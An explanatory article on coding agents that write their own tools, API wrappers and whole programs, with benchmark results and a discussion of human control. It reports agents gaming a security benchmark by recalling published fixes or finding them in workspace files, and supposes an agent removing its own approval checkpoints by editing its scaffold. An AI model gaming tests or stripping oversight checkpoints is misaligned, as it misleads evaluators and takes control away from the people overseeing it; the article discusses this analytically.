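# Can AI systems write their own APIs and apps, and what does that mean for human control?

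## What does it mean for an AI system to write its own software?

A coding agent is a computer program that uses a language model to write and run other programs. A person types a request in plain English, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and revises, often without anyone reading the code between steps. The agent gives some of the code to the person who asked and keeps some for its own use, such as a function it lacked, a connection to a database, or a small service that it calls again the following week. People describe all of this as AI systems writing their own APIs and apps, but these activities differ a good deal in what they change and in how easily anyone can undo the changes.

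### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its neural network affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates training from inference. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it does not change the weights.

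A model on its own cannot open a file or send a message. To do these things, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model: standing instructions (prompts), a memory, a set of tools and a control loop. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of four steps. The scaffold sends a prompt to the model. The model replies with text that names an action. The scaffold carries out the action by calling a tool, and the tool returns its output, which goes into the next prompt. A typical run repeats this cycle several dozen times. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. A program that sends a fixed sequence of prompts is not an agent by Hutter and Pradel's definition, because the model's replies do not affect what comes next.

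The terms "scaffold" and "harness" don't have settled meanings. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses them interchangeably for everything in the agent except the weights. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling an agent before the first request and "harness" for the software that runs it afterwards. The distinction matters to engineers but has little bearing on what an agent can change, so this section uses "scaffold" for both.

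Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put the division into a formula. An agent A at time t is a pair:

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where Σ_t = (p_t, m_t, T_t, g_t)

θ stands for the weights, and Σ stands for the scaffold, which consists of prompts p, memory m, tools T and the remaining control logic g. The execution state X is separate from both and consists of the plans and half-finished work that an agent holds during a run and normally discards at the end. Keeping θ, Σ and X distinct clears up much of the confusion about agents that "learn". An agent that reads an error message and corrects its next attempt has changed X but not θ. If it also saves a note for future runs, it has changed Σ, but θ is still the same.

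An API, or application programming interface, is the defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. An endpoint is an address where a program handles one kind of request. A tool is a function or service that an agent can call. The description of a tool given to the model lists its name, purpose and inputs, but does not need to include its code.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for this arrangement. A server lists its tools, and an agent requests the list and calls the tools it needs. According to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol as open source in November 2024. The version announced on 28 July 2026 made each request self-contained, so a server doesn't need to keep track of earlier ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification page, *Tools* (Model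 Context Protocol, 2026), uses a tool named get_weather as its example. The tool takes a city name or zip code and returns a line or two of text with the current temperature and conditions.

A specification is a written statement of what a program must do, and it sets the standard for whether the program is correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more briefly as a "specific definition of desired system behaviour". A test checks the program against the specification for one input by comparing the program's output with the expected output. Researchers who measure coding agents often use hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, because an agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. Deployment puts a program into use, after which people or other programs may depend on it.

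### Whose software is "its own"?

An agent may write software for its own use. If it lacks a function it needs, it can write one and call it, and no one else needs to know the function exists.

An AI agent may also write software for other people, such as a booking page or a payroll script. That program is the agent's own only in the sense that the agent wrote it. The agent may never run it again after handing it over. Writing the program doesn't change the agent, and any faults affect other people.

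An agent may also change the software it runs on. Its prompts, memory and control loop are text and code, so if it can edit files, it can edit these too if its permissions allow. Such an edit may change how the agent behaves on every later task.

The line between writing a tool and changing the scaffold is blurry. An agent that writes a tool and keeps it has altered its scaffold a little, because the tool becomes a member of T, which is part of Σ. Ren and colleagues distinguish between an agent's object-level skills, which act on the task, and its meta-level skills, which act on the agent's own configuration. They count writing a new tool as meta-level. In practice, a new tool has a narrower effect than a new control loop, because the tool does nothing until the agent calls it, while the control loop governs everything the agent does.

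Changing the weights is different because training derives new weights from data by a numerical procedure, usually on specialised chips, and nobody can read the result line by line as they could read a program. An agent can help, for example by writing the training code or starting the run, but the result is another model. Self-improvement is any change a system makes to its own scaffold or weights that raises its later performance. The improvement is recursive if each improved version is also better at making the next one.

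### A worked example: the weekly rainfall report

In an invented example, the manager of an orchard asks an agent for a report every Monday on how much rain fell in the past week. The agent's scaffold includes a tool for reading and writing files, a tool for running code, and get_weather. Her request arrives as text in the prompt, so it changes only the execution state X.

The agent asks for the list of tools. The get_weather tool returns current conditions but not rainfall totals, and no other tool on the list is a closer match. Again, only X has changed.

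The agent writes a function called weekly_rainfall. It takes the name of a weather station and an end date, fetches seven daily readings from a public weather service and adds them up. The new file on disk is part of the agent's environment, but it won't be part of the scaffold until something lists it as a tool.

The agent then tests the function on a week for which it has looked up the readings separately: 0, 4, 11, 0, 2, 0 and 3 millimetres. The function correctly returns 20. For a week with one missing reading, it returns −979 millimetres, because the service records a failed gauge as −999 and the function has added that to the 20 millimetres from the other six days. The agent reads this impossible result and rewrites the function to leave out missing days and mention them in its output. The file has changed, and so has X. The correction is only in the file and in the text of the current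 run. The model itself has not learned anything about rain gauges, and if it were started afresh without the file or that text, it would be just as likely to make the mistake again.

Next the agent wraps the function in a small server program and starts it. Any program on the orchard's network can now get a rainfall total by sending the right request to the server's endpoint. This is a small deployment, and it changes the set of services running on the machine.

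The agent still has to make the service available to itself in later runs. It writes a description in MCP's format, giving the service's name, purpose and two inputs, and adds the server to the scaffold's configuration. The next request for the list of tools returns weekly_rainfall too. This step adds a member to T and is the only one that changes Σ.

Finally, the agent calls the tool, receives the total and writes the report. That adds a document to the disk and some text to X.

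A week later, a new run begins with an empty X, and the agent finds the tool on its list and uses it at once. It has become better at this task, and the improvement comes entirely from the scaffold and the service behind the new entry. Anyone can check this, because deleting the entry removes the improvement, and copying it to an agent with a different model lets that agent produce the report too.

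The notation of Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, makes the same point more formally. They write a tool call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

When tool d runs with inputs u in an environment in state s, the call returns feedback f and a new state s′. The model's weights θ influence which tool it calls and with what inputs, but the call does not produce new weights. The exception would be if the tool were a training program and someone, or the agent itself, then replaced the old weights with its output. Nothing in the rainfall case does that. Many agents also reach their model only through a company's API, so the weights are not on the agent's machine.

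By Ren and colleagues' definition, the orchard's agent has improved itself, since it made a lasting change to its own scaffold based on its own experience. The improvement is hardly recursive, because a rainfall total does not help the agent write better tools.

### Five decisions in place of one question

The manager asked for the report but never saw the code, so "yes" and "no" are both defensible answers to whether a human was involved. Asking this therefore does not distinguish her case from one in which she had written half the program herself.

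Published definitions of an agent are not much help, because they disagree on whether an agent must act with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which approval checkpoints in the scaffold can raise or lower. The second approach fits the software better, since the same agent can run with checkpoints one day and without them the next. But a single scale of autonomy still combines decisions that different people, or no one, may have made, so it is more useful to ask about five decisions separately.

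| Decision | What it settles | In the rainfall case |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | What the software is for | The manager |
| Who wrote the specification? | What counts as correct | Mostly the agent |
| Who wrote the code? | How the software works | The agent |
| Who checked it? | What grounds there are for trusting it | The agent, with its own tests |
| Who released it? | When others can start to depend on it | The agent |

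The specification is the easiest of these to overlook. The manager supplied one sentence of it, and the agent decided the rest. "The past week" could mean Monday to Sunday or the seven days before the report, and the agent picked one. It also chose to leave days with a failed gauge out of the total, which can make a wet week look dry. The agent wrote the tests to fit its own reading of the request, so they caught neither problem. A person who later sees that all the tests pass learns only that the code does what the agent thought the request meant.

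Changing one detail of the story can change one answer without affecting the others. If the manager had held back a few weeks of readings with known totals and run the function on them herself, those readings would have been hidden tests, and she would have done the checking without reading any code. If a colleague had reviewed the function after the endpoint was already running, a person would have checked the code and the agent would have released it, though few engineers would recommend releasing code before checking it.

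Autonomous software creation here means producing a working program from a stated goal without a person writing or approving the code. A person may still choose the goal, write a detailed specification and decide whether to release the program, so how much people decide can differ greatly from case to case.

### Why the answer matters for control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it. What a person can adjust depends on which part of the system has changed. A tool or a prompt is text, so somebody can read it, compare it with an earlier version and delete it. Ren and colleagues point out that people can still inspect scaffold changes such as these, while training stores its changes in the weights.

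Inspection is a safeguard only if someone inspects the right part of the software. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the software show the inputs before sending them. In the orchard, the manager would see the name weekly_rainfall, a station and a date, and press "allow". She would be a human in the loop by the usual definition, since she approved the action before it happened, but she would not see the function's code, with its doubtful treatment of missing days.

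Approval checkpoints are also part of the scaffold, so an agent with permission to rewrite its control loop could remove the point at which it has to stop and ask, perhaps as a side effect of making itself faster. This could happen without any change to the model's weights θ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that safety properties may not carry over when the same model runs in a different configuration. If so, an agent that edits its own scaffold can make an earlier safety test out of date even if no one has trained or released a new model.

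## Can an agent write the tools and APIs it uses?

Agents can write working tools for themselves, and several research systems have done so since 2023. The orchard's agent wrote one tool, a rainfall function, which it tested and added to its own list. An agent that writes hundreds of tools also has to work out when an old one is close enough to reuse, and somebody pays for the ones that turn out to be useless. APIs add another difficulty because they connect to other people's programs. An agent may get the rules of another company's service wrong, or write a service of its own that strangers can break into.

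### The tool-making loop

Three systems from 2023 established the basic approach. CREATOR had a language model write a custom tool for the problem it was solving. LATM ("large language models as tool makers") had a strong model write a tool that a cheaper model could then use. Voyager played the video game Minecraft and saved working programs in a skill library so that it could call them again later.

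*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), an agent system designed to build up such a library while it solves scientific problems. TTE can start with no tools. During inference, also called test time, it changes the set of tools T in the scaffold but not the weights θ.

The agent first breaks a problem into sub-goals, and for each sub-goal it looks for a tool that it already has. It turns the description of the sub-goal, d_O, and the description of each tool, d_T, into lists of numbers called embeddings, which lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then compares them:

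sim(O, T) = cos(embed(d_O), embed(d_T))

The agent uses the best-matching tool if its similarity score reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise, the agent treats the capability as missing and writes a new tool. The score depends on the tools' descriptions and not on what their code does, so the search may miss a badly described tool or return a well-described one whose code is wrong.

To write a new tool, the model proposes a function's name, inputs and code. A verifier then checks that the code parses, that it runs, and that it makes sense in its scientific field. Lu and colleagues write the chance of passing as a product:

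P(valid) = P_syntax · P_exec · P_domain

With invented chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, about 68% of proposed tools would pass all three checks. Multiplying the chances is only correct if each is the chance of passing one check after passing the earlier ones. The formula doesn't include a comparison with a known correct answer, because in ordinary use nobody has supplied one. A function with a slightly wrong physical constant could parse, run and return a believable number. The orchard's agent had a better test because it knew what the total should be.

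The orchard's agent also repaired its function when the test failed. TTE instead discards a tool that fails, then either reasons through the problem directly or writes a single-use program. This keeps broken code out of the library, but the agent has to start again the next time it needs the same tool.

After a tool passes, TTE splits it into smaller functions before storing it, because a later problem may need only one part. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the expected reuse of k parts is at least k · p_partial times that of the whole tool, where p_partial is the chance that a future problem needs only some of the functions. With four parts and a p_partial of one half, expected reuse would at least double.

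The last check before storage is for duplicates. If a new function's similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.8, TTE rejects the new function and adds one to the existing function's usage count. When the library grows past its limit, which was 500 tools in the experiments, TTE deletes tools with low counts. These rules keep the library small, but they could also keep a faulty function in it. Suppose the orchard's agent had stored its first rainfall function, the one that added −999 to the total. The corrected version has almost the same code, so the duplicate check might well reject it and add one to the faulty version's count, making the faulty version less likely to be deleted.

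Lu and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and compared TTE with other tool-making systems and with the same model working alone. The table shows the share of problems each method got right.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words only | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| Writing a throwaway program | 31% | 21% | 36% |
| Best competing tool-based system | 37% | 24% | 56% |
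| TTE, starting with no tools | 45% | 30% | 62% |

Lu and colleagues created the SciEvo benchmark themselves, with 1,590 problems and a library of 925 tools that they built by running TTE. The two older benchmarks are therefore the better guide, and on those TTE leads the best competitor by eight and six percentage points. The lead with a current model is hard to predict, because a stronger model writes better tools but also solves more problems without them. Lu and colleagues found that tools also helped GPT-4o, and that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters often failed to write valid code.

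The agent also received a library of materials-science tools and was tested on chemistry problems. It solved 53.5% with no tools, 56.1% with the materials tools, and 59.5% when it could add its own. On physics problems, the corresponding figures were 53.5%, 58.5% and 61.8%. So tools made for another field helped the agent somewhat, and its results improved a bit further when it could make new ones.

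No person requested any of the 925 tools individually, but this is weak evidence that agents make tools on their own initiative. The scaffold calls for a new tool whenever the similarity score is too low, so Lu and colleagues made the decision to build tools when they designed the loop. It would be stronger evidence if an agent built and kept a tool when neither its instructions nor its scaffold called for one, but an experiment like theirs can't produce that.

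### When a tool pays for itself

Making a tool costs more than solving one problem, since the agent has to write, test and describe it. If M is the cost of making the tool, c₀ is the cost of doing the task once without it, and c₁ is the cost of doing the task once with it, then the tool saves money after n uses if

n > M / (c₀ − c₁)

Suppose a tool costs $2.00 to make and cuts the cost of a task from $0.30 to $0.05. Each use saves $0.25, so the tool breaks even at the eighth use, which takes about two months for a weekly rainfall report. If doing the task with the tool costs as much as doing it without, the tool never recovers the cost of making it. LATM lowers the cost of each use by having a strong model make the tool and a cheaper model use it.

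Whether a tool reaches nine uses depends heavily on how similar the tasks are. Lu and colleagues found that 40% of TTE's tools reached five uses on SciBench and 21% reached ten, compared with 15% and 5% on SciEval. At the invented prices above, between 21% and 40% of the SciBench tools would have broken even, and at most 15% of the SciEval ones. A library can still break even as a whole if a few tools are used very often, because its total savings depend on the average number of uses per tool. The agent used CREATOR's tools far less, with only 12% of them used even once on SciBench.

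The formula also leaves out upkeep. If the weather service changes its format and the repair costs $0.50, the orchard's tool needs ten uses to break even instead of eight. An error in a stored tool also spoils every report until somebody notices, rather than just one, as it would in a throwaway script. The cost of such errors belongs in c₁, though it is hard to estimate.

Some tools may be worth making even if they fail the cost test, because they save a human reviewer time. A person can read a stored function once and then know what the agent will run every week, but would have to review a new script every week. The agent's bill doesn't include the reviewer's time.

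### Wrapping an existing API

An agent often needs access to an existing service more than it needs new abilities. Most such services have a REST API, which accepts requests at web addresses, using methods such as GET to read data or POST to create it. Many companies describe their API in an OpenAPI file, which lists each operation, its inputs and how to log in. A wrapper turns those operations into tools that an agent can call through MCP.

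In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) examined 116 MCP servers from the official catalogue of July 2025. Of the 114 whose tools they could list, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on a REST API. Of those that relied wholly on one, 92% did little more than pass on the request and return the response. If people are mostly writing thin wrappers by hand, a program ought to be able to write them from the API's OpenAPI file.

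To test this, the team built a generator called AutoMCP. Its basic version is an ordinary compiler, with no language model writing the code. It reads the specification, works out the login method, and produces one tool per operation. A person only has to fill in passwords or keys. The results therefore show how much of the job needs no judgement, but little about how well language models write wrappers. This is useful because an agent could run such a generator as one of its tools.

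The researchers applied AutoMCP to 77 APIs with a total of 8,890 operations and tested 2,190 of the tools it generated. They tested every operation they could in small APIs and a varied sample in larger ones, leaving out operations that needed a paid subscription or an account they couldn't get. Claude made the calls, but the researchers' prompts named the tool and supplied valid inputs. A call counted as a success if the tool loaded, the service accepted the request, and the request had its intended effect. For example, a newly created item had to show up in a later search.

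By this test, 76% of the calls worked (1,666 of 2,190). Every sampled call succeeded in 59 of the 77 APIs, and all or most of the calls failed in 15 of the other 18. The failures were usually caused by one mistake in the specification that affected the whole API.

| Fault in the specification | Example | APIs | Sampled calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login method missing or wrong | Apaleo's file omits the address that issues access tokens | 8 | 416 |
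| Unusable base address | ADP's file has an unfilled placeholder where the address should be | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix not listed | Notion requires a version header that its file omits | 5 | 121 |
| Operation marked public that needs a login | Notion's operation for retrieving a page | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong type for an input | GitLab's project identifier is listed as a whole number, but the service treats it as text | 1 | 4 |

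Some APIs had more than one fault, so the rows add up to more than the total. In each case the generated code followed the specification, but the specification was wrong about the service. Someone writing a wrapper by hand would run into the same errors but could read the company's help pages.

The team's repair program, SpecFix, does roughly that. It loads the company's documentation and uses six fixed rules to check for conflicts with the specification, such as documentation that mentions a login when the specification lists none. GPT-4.1 then judges whether each conflict is real and proposes the smallest change that would fix it, and an ordinary program applies the change. SpecFix targets the first three faults in the table, and it found 19 of their 20 instances and repaired 16 of them correctly.

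After repair, 2,063 of the 2,190 calls worked, or 94.2%. More than half of this large improvement came from two companies, Stripe and GitHub, whose 232 sampled calls all failed before the repair and all worked after it. The share of APIs with no failures rose less, from 76.6% to 87.0%.

Some mistakes remained. For two APIs, the documentation gave no usable address, so GPT-4.1 filled in api.example.com, a placeholder address that leads nowhere useful. Leaving the fault in place and reporting it would have been better. SpecFix also broke three APIs that had worked before by adding login requirements that didn't apply to some of their operations. Anyone who runs a repair program like this needs to test the tools that already worked as well as the ones that didn't.

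APIs also change after someone has wrapped them. Running AutoMCP again produces a new wrapper but overwrites anything developers added by hand, which may include logging and safeguards. In *DeltaMCP*, Pujara, Zhu and Chen (2026) compare the old specification with the new one and ask a language model to rewrite only the affected tools. They trained the model on more than 2,000 changes to the storage API of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and tested it on a second Azure API. The method altered far fewer tools per update than AutoMCP did. They did not test it on APIs outside Azure, so it is unclear how well it works on other companies' specifications.

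### Why more tools can make an agent choose worse

GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, so a generator that makes one tool per operation gives an agent that many tools to choose from. Mastouri and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models' performance fell by between 7% and 85% as the list of tools grew. Their own tests avoided this problem because the prompts told Claude which tool to call. An agent that had to pick from the same list would probably have a success rate below 94.2%.

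One reason is that tool descriptions take up space. A model reads text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Usually, every tool's description goes into the prompt, whether or not the agent calls the tool. Dunkel (2026), in *DADL*, measured a catalogue of 1,833 tools at about 142,000 tokens, or about 77 per tool. Many models can read at most 200,000 tokens, so a list that long leaves little room for the task.

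Another likely reason is that the tools look alike. An agent has to choose tools by their descriptions, which are often poor. In a separate study that Mastouri and colleagues cite, 97.1% of 856 tools had some defect in their description, and 56% did not state their purpose clearly. An agent can manage with ten vague descriptions, but with several hundred there will be many pairs it can't tell apart.

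Developers who write MCP servers by hand leave out most of the API's operations. Across the 42 servers that Mastouri and colleagues could compare with a specification, the median server offered 19% of the available operations, and the median fell to 6% for APIs with more than 300 operations. GitHub's own server offers 51 tools. Developers tended to keep operations that read data and drop those that delete things or manage logins and permissions. Presumably this was partly out of caution about what an agent might do, and not only to keep the list short.

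AutoMCP can imitate these habits by removing operations whose labels all belong to categories that developers usually omit, and by merging pairs such as "list the workflows" and "get one workflow" into a single tool. This cut the total from 8,890 tools to 6,768, and the median per API from 73 to 49. The merged tools returned the same results as the originals in all 232 cases the team tried. The team shortened the list to help agents choose tools better, but did not measure whether it did.

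Dunkel instead keeps the tools out of the prompt. The agent sees two operations, one that searches the tool catalogue and one that runs what it finds. Listing the tools then takes about 1,000 tokens instead of about 142,000, though each search uses some too. Dunkel's company developed the format, and the comparison only counts tokens, so it doesn't show that agents get more tasks right. The agent still has to find the correct tool, and its search can miss it if the descriptions are vague.

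TTE faces the same trade-off with tools that the agent wrote for itself. Its objective rewards solved problems and subtracts a penalty λ for every tool in the library L:

maximise Σ_t [ solved(P_t, L_t) − λ · |L_t| ]

Here P_t is the problem at step t, and "solved" is 1 if the agent solves it and 0 if not. Finding the best library would require comparing a huge number of combinations, so TTE instead adds and deletes tools one problem at a time. It also shows the model only the three closest matches for each sub-goal.

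### Writing a new API, and attacking it

When an agent writes a new API, it has to build the back end behind it, the part of an application that runs on a server, stores data and answers requests. Anyone who can reach the server can send it any request, so a back end that answers every ordinary request correctly may still be unsafe.

BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether applications written by AI models work and whether they resist attack. It combines 28 scenarios, such as a service with registration and login, with 14 frameworks (ready-made bases for building web applications) in six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. The model receives an OpenAPI specification and writes the whole application. The benchmark runs the application in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and sends ordinary requests to check that it works. It then tries attacks, such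 as requesting a file by a name that leads outside the permitted folder or sending a search pattern designed to keep the server busy for hours. The application passes only if it handles all the ordinary requests correctly and no attack succeeds. The model has no access to the tests or attacks beforehand.

When BaxBench came out in early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working back end about 60% of the time, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs models wrote. Results have improved since then. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites a published score of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, counting only programs that both work and are secure. The score rises to 68.6% when the prompt names the weaknesses that the attacks will look for.

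Farinha also ran all 28 scenarios himself with Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.7, using two Python frameworks, FastAPI and Flask. The Opus 4.5 run used a single call to the model, while Opus 4.7 worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Run | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure when the prompt names the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, single call, FastAPI | 26 of 28 | 17 | 23 |
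| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, FastAPI | 23 of 28 | 16 | 20 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Flask | 24 of 28 | 18 | 15 |

Each figure comes from one attempt per scenario, so differences of two or three mean very little and don't show that the agent did worse than the single call. The gap between the first two columns is larger, at six to nine applications in every run. Neither model is Anthropic's newest, so current agents may do better.

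Farinha argues that much of the gap comes from the instructions. An application may fail a security test because the model can't write the protection, or because nobody told it that the task needed one. The same model's jump from 56.1% to 68.6% is good evidence that missing instructions explain part of the gap. The orchard's agent had a similar problem when it had to decide what "the past week" meant.

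His remedy is to give the model security requirements before it writes any code. The requirements are selected from a general manual based on the text of the task, not drawn from the tests. In the single-call run, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, so the number that worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

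An application can fail BaxBench's tests because it checks its input carefully. In the login scenario, the specification defines a login request as containing an email address and a password. The model followed this and wrote a service that rejects requests with any other fields. BaxBench's test also sends the user's name, so the service refuses the request and the test marks it as broken. In other scenarios, the stricter code refused the test's five-character password or its short secret key. Most engineers would call some of these refusals correct, and the values that the tests use are not in the specification.

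Farinha wrote the manual and built the software that delivers it, so he has an interest in the result. The BaxBench improvement is also too small to be statistically significant. The improvement was much clearer on DualGauge, a benchmark of shorter Python tasks, where the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. But DualGauge uses a language model to judge the test results, and in two tasks the model passed code that had not run.

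BaxBench runs only one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 kinds of weakness overall, so "secure" means only that those attacks failed. The security tests never return a result for two of the 28 scenarios, so the highest possible score is 26. *BackendForge* (2026) addresses the problem of unstated values by admitting an extra test only if it follows from the specification the model can see. Its tasks are also much larger than BaxBench's, averaging about 42 operations per back end (2,345 across 56).

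Security scores are lower still when agents fix code that other people wrote. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best results from April 2026 were 84.9% for fixes that worked and 24% for fixes that were also secure. Endor Labs sells security software, and its tasks differ too much from BaxBench's for a direct comparison. Endor Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures. In June, Compagna (2026), writing for the company, found that some agents had earned part of their scores by recalling the published fix or finding it in files left in the workspace. After he corrected for this, the gap between working and secure fixes was still wide.

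The choice of framework may matter more for security than the choice of agent. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's page. The prompts listed the features and left security to the agents. Over 12 sessions and 33 kinds of attack, Claude Code met 84.7% of the most important requirements and Codex met 83.3%. The frameworks differed much more. Amplifying, the group that published the study, reports 92–96% for FastAPI and 73–75% for Next.js, a JavaScript framework. The study is small and covers only two frameworks, but it suggests that people can influence security by choosing the framework, even without reading the agent's code.

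## Can agents build a complete program from a specification?

The back ends in BaxBench are small, and the model receives a list of every operation they must offer. A complete program has more parts, and someone has to decide how to divide it, how the parts exchange data and how users install it. The strongest agents can now do all of this for programs of several thousand lines if the specification is detailed. On three benchmarks from 2026, leading models' success rates range from about 7% to 88%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the agent is given and how each benchmark defines success.

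### How the benchmarks work

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns 17 open-source projects into software-building tasks for AI agents. One task asks for a parser that reads TOML, a format for configuration files, and turns it into data other programs can use. The agent starts in a container with an empty folder, the usual programming tools and two documents. The first document describes the required behaviour. The second, the interface contract, fixes the names of the functions, their inputs and the errors they must report, and the agent decides everything else.

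One requirement is that the parser must let its user supply a converter that keeps the exact value of decimals, because computers normally store 0.1 as a binary approximation. A hidden test reads 0.1 with such a converter and checks that the result is exactly 0.1. The documents also say that whole numbers must bypass the converter. If the converter returns a list, the parser must report a value error rather than the one it uses for invalid TOML. A programmer could easily get the decimals right and overlook that last rule.

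The agent has two hours. It can write and run tests of its own, but the container holds no hidden tests, blocks code-hosting sites and refuses to install the original package. When the agent submits its folder, the benchmark's software copies the folder into a fresh container with no network, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The fresh container catches programs that worked only because of something the agent had installed elsewhere. For a submitted folder W and a set of hidden tests H, the score is

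R(W) = 1 if W passes every test in H, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark score is the average of R over all the tasks, so a program that passes 99% of its tests earns nothing.

Such a strict rule is fair only if the tests are sound. Before releasing a task, Yang, Shi and colleagues checked that the original project, adapted to the new function names, passed every test and that deliberately broken versions failed. They also had an agent attempt the task, then looked for faults in the task itself. In one case, the programming tools in the container already included the original software, which the agent could have used as an answer key.

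### How often agents succeed

Zero2Repo's public results cover 18 combinations of model and scaffold, each with one run per task. The table gives a selection.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved (of 17) | Total working time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $196 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 5 h 18 min | $81 |
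| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 | 10 h 14 min | $178 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | 3 h 45 min | $16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo, OpenCode | 1 | 11 h 0 min | $7 |

GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 15 out of 17, averaging about 15 minutes and less than $5 per task. The score is impressive, but 17 tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 64% to 99%.

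Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved three more tasks in one scaffold than in another. Some of this difference may be luck, since each combination of model and scaffold had only one try. Astra solved four tasks in Codex that it missed in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and one in OpenCode that it missed in Codex.

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, with just over half the tasks in Python. The median project behind the tasks has about 7,400 lines of code. The team at Meta ran 13 models four times each in the same simple scaffold, with no internet access and a four-hour limit. The average success rate for a single attempt ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 61.2%. The team didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, so the results don't show whether E2E-SWE is harder than Zero2Repo.

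Earlier benchmarks of this kind produced much lower scores. On NL2Repo-Bench, a set of 104 Python projects, most of the same 13 models solved only around 10%. The agents' mistakes may not explain all of these failures, because the benchmark uses the original projects' tests, which may check details that its specifications leave out. Farinha ran into the same problem with BaxBench's five-character password.

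For E2E-SWE, engineers working with a language model wrote the tests first, then a specification that covers everything the tests check. Other agents then looked for mismatches between the two, partly by studying failed attempts. In a final audit of 744 attempts, Claude Opus 5 found 29 in which it judged the task to be at fault for at least one failed test. Counting those tests as passed would have turned 16 attempts, or 2.2%, into successes. Opus 5 was judging some of its own work, but even if it missed half of the faulty tests, the scores would probably change by only a few percentage points.

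### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detailed specification with a finished program. Agents get the program's documentation and its executable, the version a computer runs. They can run it any number of times but cannot read its code. They must write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. The 200 targets range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Hidden tests compare the two programs' output and the files they create.

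In the first results, from May 2026, none of the nine models rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two settings, using C at one and Python at the other. The project's leaderboard, *ProgramBench* (2026), listed GPT-5.5 as having solved 0.5% of the programs, or one in 200, and nearly solved 13.5%.

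Scores have risen since then, but the latest ones should be read with caution. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the model scored 7.0% on what appears to be ProgramBench, since the stated margin of error matches 14 successes in 200 tasks. Two models ranked higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards led the earlier Claude Fable 5 to refuse some test prompts or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and puts its fallback rate on ProgramBench at 100%. If Fable 5.1 behaves similarly, another model may have produced some or all of its 7.0% score.

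An agent on ProgramBench has to work out what the program should do as well as write it, and Ding and colleagues point out that working this out can be the harder part. In that respect, ProgramBench is closer to ordinary work, where requirements are often incomplete. But the agent can also try any input on the old program and get an exact answer, which isn't possible in most projects, including the orchard manager's.

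This kind of test is most relevant to companies that want to replace software they already have. In RepoZero, another benchmark from 2026, the agent receives a description of an existing library's API and has to reproduce the library in a different language. The checks compare the two versions' outputs. According to Ding and colleagues, its 600 tasks come from only 35 repositories, and each covers one way of using the API, so solving one takes much less than rebuilding the library.

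ProgramBench also shows how models organise code when nobody tells them to. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that 60% of the solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests had 3 code files or fewer. The median solution had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the original programs. Models also wrote far fewer but longer functions than the human programmers did.

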